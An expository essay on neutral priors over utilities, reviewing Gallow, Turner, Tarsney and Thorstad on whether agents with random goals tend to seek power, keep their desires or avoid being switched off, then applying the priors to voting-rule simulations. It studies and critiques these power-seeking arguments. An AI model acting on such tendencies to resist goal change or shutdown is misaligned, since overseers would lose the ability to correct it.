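|---|---|---|
| Mirror image of simplex | 25.0% | 13.5% |
| Cube | 29.2% | 25.0% |
| Spherical | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| Cauchy | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Simplex | 36.1% | 40.0% |

Averaging over outcomes makes a gamble's utility less likely to be extreme, which usually lowers its chance of ranking first among three options. But an exponential utility falls below its mean 63% of the time, so under the simplex prior even a gamble with exactly the mean utility beats a sure option more often than not.

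Under a neutral prior, the gamble's chance of being best can be anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2, depending on how far the agent's favourite is above its second choice. We call the four utilities a, b, c and d, from highest to lowest. The gamble is equally likely to involve any of the six pairs. It always wins with a and b, and always loses with any pair that doesn't include a. With a and c it wins if a − b is greater than b − c, and with a and d it wins if a − b is greater than b − d. An observer who knows only that the options are alike therefore can't tell whether the chance is above or below 1/3.

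### Do agents with random goals choose the same means?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. This is the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, and it is part of Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous by default. Gallow tests the thesis on Sia, the AI with unknown desires, under three main conditions on the observer's probabilities:

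1. Every outcome has the same average utility.
2. The distribution of each outcome's utility is symmetric about that average.
3. The utilities of different outcomes are independent.

These conditions imply that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent symmetric numbers, so it is symmetric about 0. The conditions don't quite imply neutrality, because one outcome's utility may be more spread out than another's.

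The simplex prior violates the symmetry condition, because under it Sia chooses Amsterdam for certain over a coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff with probability 4/9 instead of 1/2. Its utilities are also not independent, but drawing them from exponential distributions fixes this. The asymmetry remains however the prior is represented, since every prior that meets Gallow's conditions makes the probability of this choice 1/2.

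With more than two acts, the odds of each being best need not be equal. Gallow assumes that no outcome could result from two different acts, which is plausible if the description of an outcome includes the act that led to it. Each of n acts then has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best. To be best, an act must beat n − 1 rivals, and it has an even chance against each. Beating one rival suggests that the act's expected utility is high, which makes it more likely to beat the others too, so the joint probability is at least the product of the separate ones. For three acts the minimum is 25%, and the table shows that under the cube and spherical priors, a gamble's chance of being best gets arbitrarily close to this minimum as the number of options it covers grows.

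The assumption about outcomes is necessary because, if options 3 and 4 were also available for certain, the gamble between them could never be better than both.

Gallow also finds a bias against leaving things to chance when all the utilities are normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, as in the spherical prior. Spreading an act's probability over more outcomes lowers the standard deviation of its expected utility, as with the kinds of week in Bangkok. An act with a larger standard deviation is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being the best.

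Gallow's proof has a gap because he assumes that an act's chance of beating each rival grows with the act's standard deviation, which is false when the act turns out worse than average. We can fix this by pairing each value above the average with the value equally far below it. The gains then outweigh the losses if there are at least three acts, but with two acts the odds stay even.

A more serious limitation is that the bias depends on the normal distribution and doesn't follow from Gallow's three conditions. Suppose each utility has a random sign, and its size is 10 to the power of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1,000. These utilities are independent and symmetric, with mean 0. In our menu, the gamble's expected utility is now about half of the larger of its two utilities in size, and halving a utility rarely changes which option is best. Because the gamble has two chances of a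 huge utility, it is best about 37.5% of the time, or 46% if it has ten equally likely outcomes. An observer who accepts the three conditions but expects desires of vastly different strengths should predict a bias *towards* chance.

In any case, Gallow doubts that the bias against chance supports Bostrom's thesis, because an agent that improved its own intellect would probably find its future harder to predict.

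### Predictions that hold under every neutral prior

Gallow finds two other biases that depend much less on the prior. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them so that she will choose a. She might care about the change itself, so "a with the old desires" and "a with the new desires" count as different outcomes. If she keeps her desires, she gets the better of two outcomes, and if she changes them, she gets a third. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. Under any neutral prior without ties, the probability is exactly 2/3, because each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best.

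The list of outcomes still affects this number. If Sia cares only about whether she gets a or b, then half of the time she strictly prefers to keep her desires, and otherwise she is indifferent. If she breaks ties with a coin flip, she keeps her desires with probability 3/4.

The other bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later. In Gallow's example, Sia sees one prize a day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and she correctly predicts her own later choices, she waits on the first day unless the first prize is her favourite. Under every neutral prior without ties, the probability that she waits is 4/5.

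Gallow warns against reading the bias towards future choices as a drive to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette could lead to more choices, so the bias favours playing.

These predictions use only the ranking of the sure outcomes, and neutrality fixes the probability of every ranking. The observer needs more than neutrality when an act mixes outcomes, whether by chance or over time. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which an agent chooses among three paths, collects a reward in every state it visits, and values later rewards less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 measures its patience. If each state's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, one path is best with probability 10/24 and the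 other two with probability 7/24 each. If the rewards are instead uniform between 0 and 1, the probabilities are (3 − γ)/6 for the first path and (3 + γ)/12 for each of the others.

We get these numbers if going up leads to a state where the agent stays forever, with reward a in each period, while going down leads to a state with reward b for one period and then to a permanent choice between states with rewards c and d. After rescaling, the agent compares a with

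(1 − γ)·b + γ·max(c, d).

For uniform rewards, a exceeds any number x between 0 and 1 with probability 1 − x. The mean of b is 1/2 and the mean of max(c, d) is 2/3, so going up is best with probability 1 − (1 − γ)/2 − 2γ/3 = (3 − γ)/6. The formula for two-valued rewards comes from listing the 16 possible cases and splitting ties evenly.

A path's discounted visits work like the probabilities in a lottery, so our angle rule applies here too. When γ is 1/2, going up corresponds to the point (1, 0, 0, 0), and the other two paths to (0, ½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 0, ½). The angle at the first point is 33.6 degrees, so going up is best with probability 40.7% under the spherical prior. The probability is 41.7% under the cube prior and 35.6% under the simplex prior.

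For a very patient agent, the choice of neutral prior hardly matters as long as ties have probability zero. As γ approaches 1, b matters less, and every such prior gives a probability close to 1/3, the chance that a is the highest of a, c and d. A prior with two-valued rewards still gives 41.7% for any γ below 1, because a often ties with the better of c and d, and b then breaks the tie.

### Counting relabellings

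*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) defines an act's optimality probability as the chance that the act is optimal for a reward function drawn from a given distribution. It notes that what optimal behaviour tends to look like "seems to depend on one's prior beliefs", and therefore compares all the relabelled versions of a distribution instead of choosing one.

Suppose one door leads to Amsterdam and another to a choice between Bangkok and Cardiff. An agent that strictly prefers the first door likes Amsterdam best. If we swap its utility for Amsterdam with its utility for either Bangkok or Cardiff, it likes that other city best and prefers the second door. So for any three different utilities, two ways of assigning them to the cities favour the second door for every one that favours the first.

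The general theorem applies when the possibilities behind one door include a relabelled copy of those behind another. For any distribution over utility functions, at least as many relabelled versions then favour the door with more possibilities as favour the other. Later in the thesis, Turner shows that the majority grows with the difference in possibilities, and extends the result to agents that don't choose optimally. The main application is to agents that can be switched off. If a model represents being switched off as a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on gives access to many states, then most relabellings favour staying on.

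The count includes distributions that are not neutral, but it doesn't measure how plausible each relabelled version is. An observer who is certain that the agent wants to go to Amsterdam should bet on the first door, even though most relabellings of that belief favour the second. Relabelling a neutral prior leaves it unchanged, so the majority result then compares the doors' probabilities under that prior.

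### Ranking situations by power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by Christian Tarsney, assumes neutrality and the two weak conditions described earlier. These two conditions rule out total indifference but don't exclude any region of the cube of utilities. Tarsney explicitly declines to assume that utilities are uniform or independent, because ignorance about an agent's goals doesn't clearly justify either assumption.

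In this framework, an agent's power in a situation depends on the set of lotteries it can bring about there. Tarsney compares these sets in several ways:

- If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more besides, the agent is more likely to choose the larger set, but not certain to (Proposition 1). The extra lotteries are best for some range of utilities, and every such range has positive probability. Otherwise the agent may be indifferent between the situations and flip a coin.
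- If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 (Proposition 2). For example, it would rather have a guaranteed choice of any holiday than a choice that fails 10% of the time and then sends it to one of the other holidays at random.
- If the larger set only contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set (Proposition 3), but it may not be more likely.

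For the last case, Tarsney gives an example in which extra lotteries don't help. Going up leads to options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down leads to a choice between two lotteries over the same options, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping options 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down offers a counterpart of the upper lottery plus an extra one. But the agent goes up if it prefers option 1 to option 2, and down if it prefers option 2, so the odds are even.

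Tarsney also proves that the agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger set if that set extends in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of the smaller one. The appendix uses the lotteries from our worked menu to show that this still doesn't make the choice certain. The agent can either choose between options 1 and 2 or take a 50–50 gamble between options 3 and 4, and it takes the gamble if it prefers both 3 and 4 to the other options.

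By our earlier count, an agent under a neutral prior without ties chooses the pair of sure options with probability between 1/2 and 5/6. The cube prior gives 70.8%, the spherical prior 69.6% and the simplex prior 63.9%. The pair is therefore more likely than the gamble under all three priors. The gamble is more likely to be chosen than a third sure option would be under the simplex prior, but less likely under the other two.

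### Where power gives no ranking

There are also situations that no such ranking can compare. Tarsney proves this (Proposition 5) with an agent that has *n* options and two ways to influence a random outcome. It can eliminate one option and get each of the others with equal probability, or it can favour one option, getting it with probability 3/(*n* + 2) and each of the others with probability 1/(*n* + 2). An agent that hates one option and likes all the others equally will eliminate the one it hates, while an agent that loves one option and is indifferent between the rest will favour the one it loves. A neutral prior can put nearly all of its probability on either type of agent, so neutrality alone doesn't make either choice more likely.

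With three options, this choice depends on t, the position of the middle option between the worst and the best. Eliminating the worst option gives an expected utility of (1 + t)/2, and favouring the best gives 3/5 + t/5. The agent therefore eliminates an option when t exceeds 1/3, which has the following probabilities:

| Prior | Agent eliminates an option |
|---|---|
| Simplex | 50.0% |
| Cube | 66.7% |
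| Spherical | 68.2% |
| Mirror image of simplex | 80.0% |

With reversal symmetry, an observer could rank the two choices here, because t would be at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The observer could also rank them on longer lists. If we set the worst utility to 0 and the best to 1, the agent eliminates when the other n − 2 utilities sum to more than (2n − 5)/3. Under reversal symmetry, that sum is distributed symmetrically about (n − 2)/2, so the odds are even with four options, and favouring is at least as likely as eliminating with five or more.

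Other pairs of situations stay unranked even under reversal symmetry. Suppose an agent with four options can either pick two and get each with probability 50%, or pick one and get it with probability 70% and each of the others with probability 10%. If its utilities are 0, 0, 1 and 1 in random order, picking two gives an expected utility of 1 and picking one gives 0.8. If they are 0, ½, ½ and 1 in random order, picking two gives 0.75 and picking one gives 0.8. The better choice therefore depends on the prior, even though both priors are neutral and reversal-symmetric.

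Tarsney thinks power predicts behaviour better when an agent could gain almost complete control. Whatever its utilities, an expected-utility maximiser would never prefer another situation to one in which it could bring about any outcome it chose. In practice, though, the agent may have to take a risk to gain that control. Calculating how likely agents are to accept such risks requires a specific prior, so Tarsney leaves this to future research.

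Suppose the agent can have Amsterdam for certain, or take a gamble with a 75% chance of a free choice among all three holidays and a 25% chance of Cardiff. It refuses the gamble if Amsterdam is its favourite, and accepts if Amsterdam is its least favourite or Cardiff is its favourite. In the remaining sixth of cases, Amsterdam is in the middle and Cardiff is last, and the agent accepts if Amsterdam's utility is less than 3/4 of the way from Cardiff's to the third holiday's. The probability of accepting is 62.5% under the cube prior, 62.8% under the spherical prior and 64.3% under the simplex prior. Any neutral prior without ties gives a probability between 50% and 66.7%. Because the rankings decide most cases in this example, choosing the wrong neutral prior has little effect on the prediction.

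### Is a neutral prior right for a designed agent?

We can learn nothing from a result that holds for every neutral prior about an agent for which no neutral prior is appropriate. This is one of five objections that Thorstad (2024) raises in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* to using such theorems as evidence that AI will try to take control from humanity. Turner and co-authors assume almost nothing about how people design AI systems, but we want to know what agents will do given the choices their designers make. Designers may find it hard to choose good goals, but Thorstad says this needs a separate argument.

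To illustrate the problem, Thorstad describes an agent that could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the correct moral values among these options would favour something other than helping. That gives us no reason to expect harm from an agent with even a moderate grasp of morality, because counting reassignments leaves out what we know about its goals.

Tarsney responds to both Gallow and Thorstad by filling a gap they had identified, with a general proof that some forms of power attract agents with random goals. The paper doesn't answer the objection about designers. Tarsney says it gives no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random, and that their values might predictably make them uninterested in power.

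Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose an agent's designers replace the single switched-off state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem now implies that most relabellings favour entering it.

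For example, if the agent can end up permanently in either of two working states or be switched off, then under a neutral prior without ties, being switched off is the best outcome with probability 1/3. If four Dreamland states replace the switched-off state, the best outcome is in Dreamland with probability 4/6.

Thorstad thinks Turner and co-authors face a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, both here and in the earlier case where being switched off counted as one state. But if agents really would enter Dreamland, designers have a simple way to make them harmless.

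The first alternative seems much more plausible, and the problem is the same as with the two Bangkok flights. Four ways of counting sheep should count as four options only if the agent might care about the differences between them as much as about the difference between sleeping and working. The observer still has to make that judgement, even when using results that hold for all neutral priors.

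## What difference does the choice make in voting research?

In an election, the ballot lists the options, and researchers who simulate electorates rarely need to predict individual voters. For most of their questions, the choice of neutral prior makes no difference.

### When only rankings count

If voters draw their preferences independently from any neutral prior without ties, their rankings follow the Impartial Culture. Plurality voting, the Borda count and many other rules use only rankings. The cube, spherical and simplex priors therefore produce the same distribution of winners under these rules, and the same distribution of majority cycles.

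This is also true of *coalitional manipulation*, the main subject of Durand's thesis. An election is manipulable if the voters who prefer some candidate to the winner could get that candidate elected by changing their ballots while everyone else votes sincerely. Whether a voter would join the manipulation depends only on which of the two candidates they prefer. Durand therefore treats the spherical prior as equivalent to the Impartial Culture for rules that use rankings.

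The equivalence depends on the manipulators knowing how everyone else will vote. Suppose a voter in a plurality election prefers A to B and B to C, and the ballot can matter only by breaking a tie for first place. A coin flip settles any tie that remains. Let t be the voter's utility for B on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. Compared with voting for A, voting for B lowers the voter's expected utility by 1 − t in a tie between A and B and by 1/2 in a tie between A and C, but raises it by t/2 in a tie between B and C. If the last tie is twice as likely as each of the others, the voter should vote for B when t exceeds 3/4. The probability that t exceeds 3/4 is 25% under the cube prior, 23.2% under the spherical prior and 14.3% under the simplex prior. So the prior can affect even plurality voting if voters are uncertain about the result.

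### Ratings and approvals

The prior also matters for voting rules that use more than a ranking. In *range voting*, voters give each candidate a mark and the highest total wins. Suppose there are three candidates and every voter gives 1 to their favourite, 0 to their least favourite and t to the other. How often would plurality voting elect the same candidate as range voting?

In a large electorate, the totals are approximately normal, so the answer depends only on the correlation between the two rules' scores. If t has mean a and t² has mean b, this correlation is

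(1 − a/2) / √(1 − a + b).

It is 0.82 under the cube and spherical priors and 0.88 under the simplex prior. We can make the same calculation for the Borda count, which in effect sets t to 1/2 for everyone. The table also shows how often a voter approves of two candidates, if voters approve of every candidate whose utility is above the average of the three.

| Prior | Voter approves of two candidates | Plurality elects the range winner | Borda elects the range winner |
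|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 33.3% | 77.1% | 84.3% |
| Cube | 50.0% | 72.2% | 84.9% |
| Spherical | 50.0% | 72.4% | 85.5% |
| Mirror image of simplex | 66.7% | 67.5% | 84.3% |

Choosing between the cube and the sphere hardly matters here. Reversal symmetry matters much more when comparing plurality with range voting, because plurality does better when voters tend to have one strong favourite.

For approval voting, the cube and the sphere can give exactly the same results. Suppose voters approve of candidates with positive utility. In SVVAMP's Cubic Uniform model, and in its Spheroid model with the default stretching factor of 1, a voter approves of each candidate with probability 1/2, independently of the others. In both models, the number of candidates a voter approves of is also independent of how the voter ranks the candidates. The two models therefore give the same joint distribution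 of rankings and approvals, and the same rate of manipulation.

### Manipulation in simulated and real elections

Durand's reference simulation draws 10,000 electorates, each with 33 voters and five candidates, from the spherical prior with an approval threshold. The numbers of voters and candidates are small because the share of manipulable elections seems to approach 100% for most rules as either number grows, which would make the rules hard to compare.

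Three closely related rules did best. *Instant-runoff voting* repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places among those remaining. The *exhaustive ballot* does the same but holds a new vote in each round. The third rule elects the *Condorcet winner*, a candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and uses instant-runoff voting if there is none. Durand suggests that these rules are hard to manipulate because a coalition must use its votes both to keep its candidate in the race and to get the sincere winner eliminated, which can require different ballots.

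The two-round system generally came next. Range voting, approval voting, the Borda count and Coombs' method, which eliminates the candidate with the most last-place rankings, were among the worst.

Under *veto*, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins. Successful manipulation of this rule depends heavily on the coalition's skill. A coalition could manipulate the result in 91% of the simulated elections, but succeeded in only 3% if every member simply put the desired candidate first and the sincere winner last. All their votes then counted against the sincere winner, which left them no control over who won instead.

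Durand also cites proofs that, with three candidates, the share of manipulable elections tends to about 17% for the exhaustive ballot, 50% for veto, and 100% for plurality and the Borda count as the number of voters grows. These proofs use the Impartial Culture, so the limits are the same for every neutral prior without ties.

Durand then tested the rules on 168 real datasets, with between 10 and nearly 300,000 voters and between three and 14 candidates. They include political elections, votes in professional associations, and ratings of comics and wine. The average share of manipulable elections was:

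- 9% for instant-runoff voting and its two relatives
- 37% for the two-round system
- between 56% and 58% for Maximin and Schulze's method, which both use head-to-head majorities
- close to 90% or higher for approval voting, range voting, the Borda count, Coombs' method and veto

The order is much the same as in the simulations. It differed when Durand placed voters and candidates along a single political spectrum, where the two-round system did slightly better than instant-runoff voting. Durand concludes that the real elections looked more like the spherical simulations, or those with a spectrum of several dimensions, than like those with a single dimension.

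This is some support for simulating voters with the spherical prior, but almost none for preferring it to the cube prior. Most of these rules use only rankings, so any other neutral prior without ties would have done equally well. The real data provide little evidence about the other rules, because 151 of the 168 datasets contain only rankings. Durand filled in evenly spaced utilities for those datasets, so the results for range and approval voting depend partly on that choice. The averages also give a lot of weight to one source, which supplied 75 of the datasets, and rely on the assumption that the recorded ballots were sincere.

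### Describing a polarised electorate

The spherical prior can still be a useful baseline for describing polarised electorates, such as one whose voters cluster around a typical preference in a von Mises–Fisher distribution. In such electorates, utilities affect the results of ranking-based rules too, because a voter who is nearly indifferent between two candidates has neighbours on the sphere who rank them the other way.

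In one of Durand's simulations, the typical voter starts out caring only that candidate 1 wins, gradually moves to evenly spaced utilities for five candidates, and ends up caring only that candidate 5 loses. Between the two ends, the typical voter's ranking never changes, and neither does the concentration of the other voters around it. Yet the voting rules generally become more manipulable. At the start, few voters prefer anyone to candidate 1, but by the end, four candidates have realistic support.

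The usual model of a clustered electorate uses only rankings. In the *Mallows model*, a ranking σ has probability proportional to

e^(−κ·δ(σ, σ₀)),

where σ₀ is the central ranking, δ is typically the number of pairs of candidates that the two rankings order differently, and κ sets the concentration. If the central ranking is A > B > C, then A > C > B and B > A > C are always equally probable, since each reverses one pair.

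The von Mises–Fisher distribution can distinguish between them. Suppose the typical voter's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.2 and 0, and κ is 2. Integrating the density over the arcs of the circle gives A > B > C probability 45%, A > C > B 33% and B > A > C 12%. Voters disagree mostly about B and C, because the typical voter is nearly indifferent between them. This is an advantage if the data include utilities. With rankings alone, the researcher has to infer the strength of preferences from how often voters reverse each pair, and the result depends on the model.

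Durand and colleagues also say that the Mallows model, unlike the von Mises–Fisher distribution, has no maximum-entropy property. This seems wrong. Among distributions over rankings with a given average distance from σ₀, the Mallows model has the highest entropy, for the same reason that fixing a mean leads to an exponential density. The von Mises–Fisher distribution also has the highest entropy, but with a different quantity held fixed.

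Durand has since returned to models of rankings, which don't require a prior over utilities. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) uses the *Perturbed Culture*, in which one ranking is more probable than the others, which are all equally probable. Durand finds that a rule's vulnerability changes abruptly at a critical concentration, which depends on the rule and the number of candidates. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) uses the same model to rank a wider range of rules.

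### The complaint that nobody votes like this

The standard criticism of the Impartial Culture is that real electorates don't look like it. In Durand's data, there was a Condorcet winner 96% of the time. Under the Impartial Culture, a large electorate has one 91.2% of the time with three candidates and less often with more, and most of the real elections had more than three. The criticism applies equally to every neutral prior from which voters' utilities are drawn independently, so it still holds if the cube is replaced with the sphere.

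Researchers still use the Impartial Culture heavily. In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024), Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues examined papers from three major AI conferences, nearly all published between 2010 and 2023. Of the 130 papers with experiments on rankings, 54.6% used the Impartial Culture and 28.5% used the Mallows model. The Impartial Culture was the only data source in 16.2%, which they find "a bit worrisome" because they consider the model highly unrealistic. In *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025), Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues add that such reliance casts doubt on how far a paper's results generalise.

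The usual reply is that a baseline doesn't have to describe real voters. Boehmer and colleagues largely accept this. The Impartial Culture has no parameters to set, so every experiment that uses it draws from the same distribution, and researchers can compare their results directly. Boehmer and colleagues recommend using other models alongside it. Durand and colleagues defend their uniform measure in the same way.

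I think the reply works for papers that use the Impartial Culture as one test among several. It doesn't defend a paper that tests a rule only on the Impartial Culture and then recommends it for real elections, because that treats the baseline as a forecast of how people will vote. This is risky, because in Durand's own simulations the rules ranked differently when voters and candidates lay along a single political spectrum.

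### Adding up utilities

Some researchers measure how well an election serves the voters as a group, usually by adding up their utilities. The *distortion* of a voting rule compares the highest total any candidate could have achieved with the total for the candidate the rule elects. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) study its average version, the ratio of the expected values of these two totals. They draw each voter's value for each candidate independently from a common distribution, so the rankings follow the Impartial Culture.

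The result depends heavily on how values are distributed. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, even choosing a candidate at random has an average distortion of at most 2, because the candidate's expected total is half the number of voters and the highest possible total is the number of voters.

Suppose there are n voters and m candidates, and each value is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and otherwise 0. With probability at least 63%, at least one voter values some candidate at 1. But voters who value every candidate at 0 also submit rankings, which they fill in at random, so the rankings contain almost no information about where the value lies. If n is at least 6m·ln m, no rule that uses only rankings achieves an expected total value above 4/m. The average distortion is therefore at least 0.158m, or nearly 16 with 100 candidates.

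A little information about voters' values greatly reduces distortion. For any distribution of this all-or-nothing kind, Caragiannis and Fehrs give a method that asks each voter how much they value the candidate at one chosen position in their ranking. Its average distortion is at most 27, regardless of the number of candidates. For general distributions, a randomised version also asks each voter one question, but the bound on its average distortion grows with the logarithm of m and with the logarithm of the variance divided by the squared mean.

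The two distributions differ in distortion because of how much one voter's utilities count against another's. A prior on the utility space doesn't specify this, so the contrast is not a reason to choose one prior over another. Adding a tiny amount to every value in the second example, drawn uniformly and independently, removes the ties and hardly changes the totals. On average, all but about one voter then have preferences drawn from the cube prior, as all voters do when values are uniform between 0 and 1. Two electorates can therefore have almost the same distribution of preferences but completely different distortion.

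The warning by Durand and colleagues against comparing agents therefore applies to totals as well. Their two agents from the first section have utility vectors (0.00, 0.71, −0.71) and (0.57, 0.22, −0.79). Moving from option 1 to option 2 raises the first agent's utility by 0.71 and lowers the second's by 0.35, which looks like an overall gain. But if we triple the second agent's vector, that agent's loss becomes 1.05, and the same move looks like an overall loss.

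Giving every vector length 1 doesn't solve the problem, because other conventions are just as consistent with the voters' choices and can favour a different candidate. Suppose ten voters have utilities 1, 0 and ½ for A, B and C, while eleven have 0, 1 and 0. On this 0-to-1 scale, B has the highest total, 11 to A's 10. If we rescale each voter's vector to sum 0 and length 1, A has the highest total, 2.58 to B's 1.91. Range voting can use either scale as a rule for filling in ballots, but we can't determine from either scale which candidate would leave the voters better off in total.
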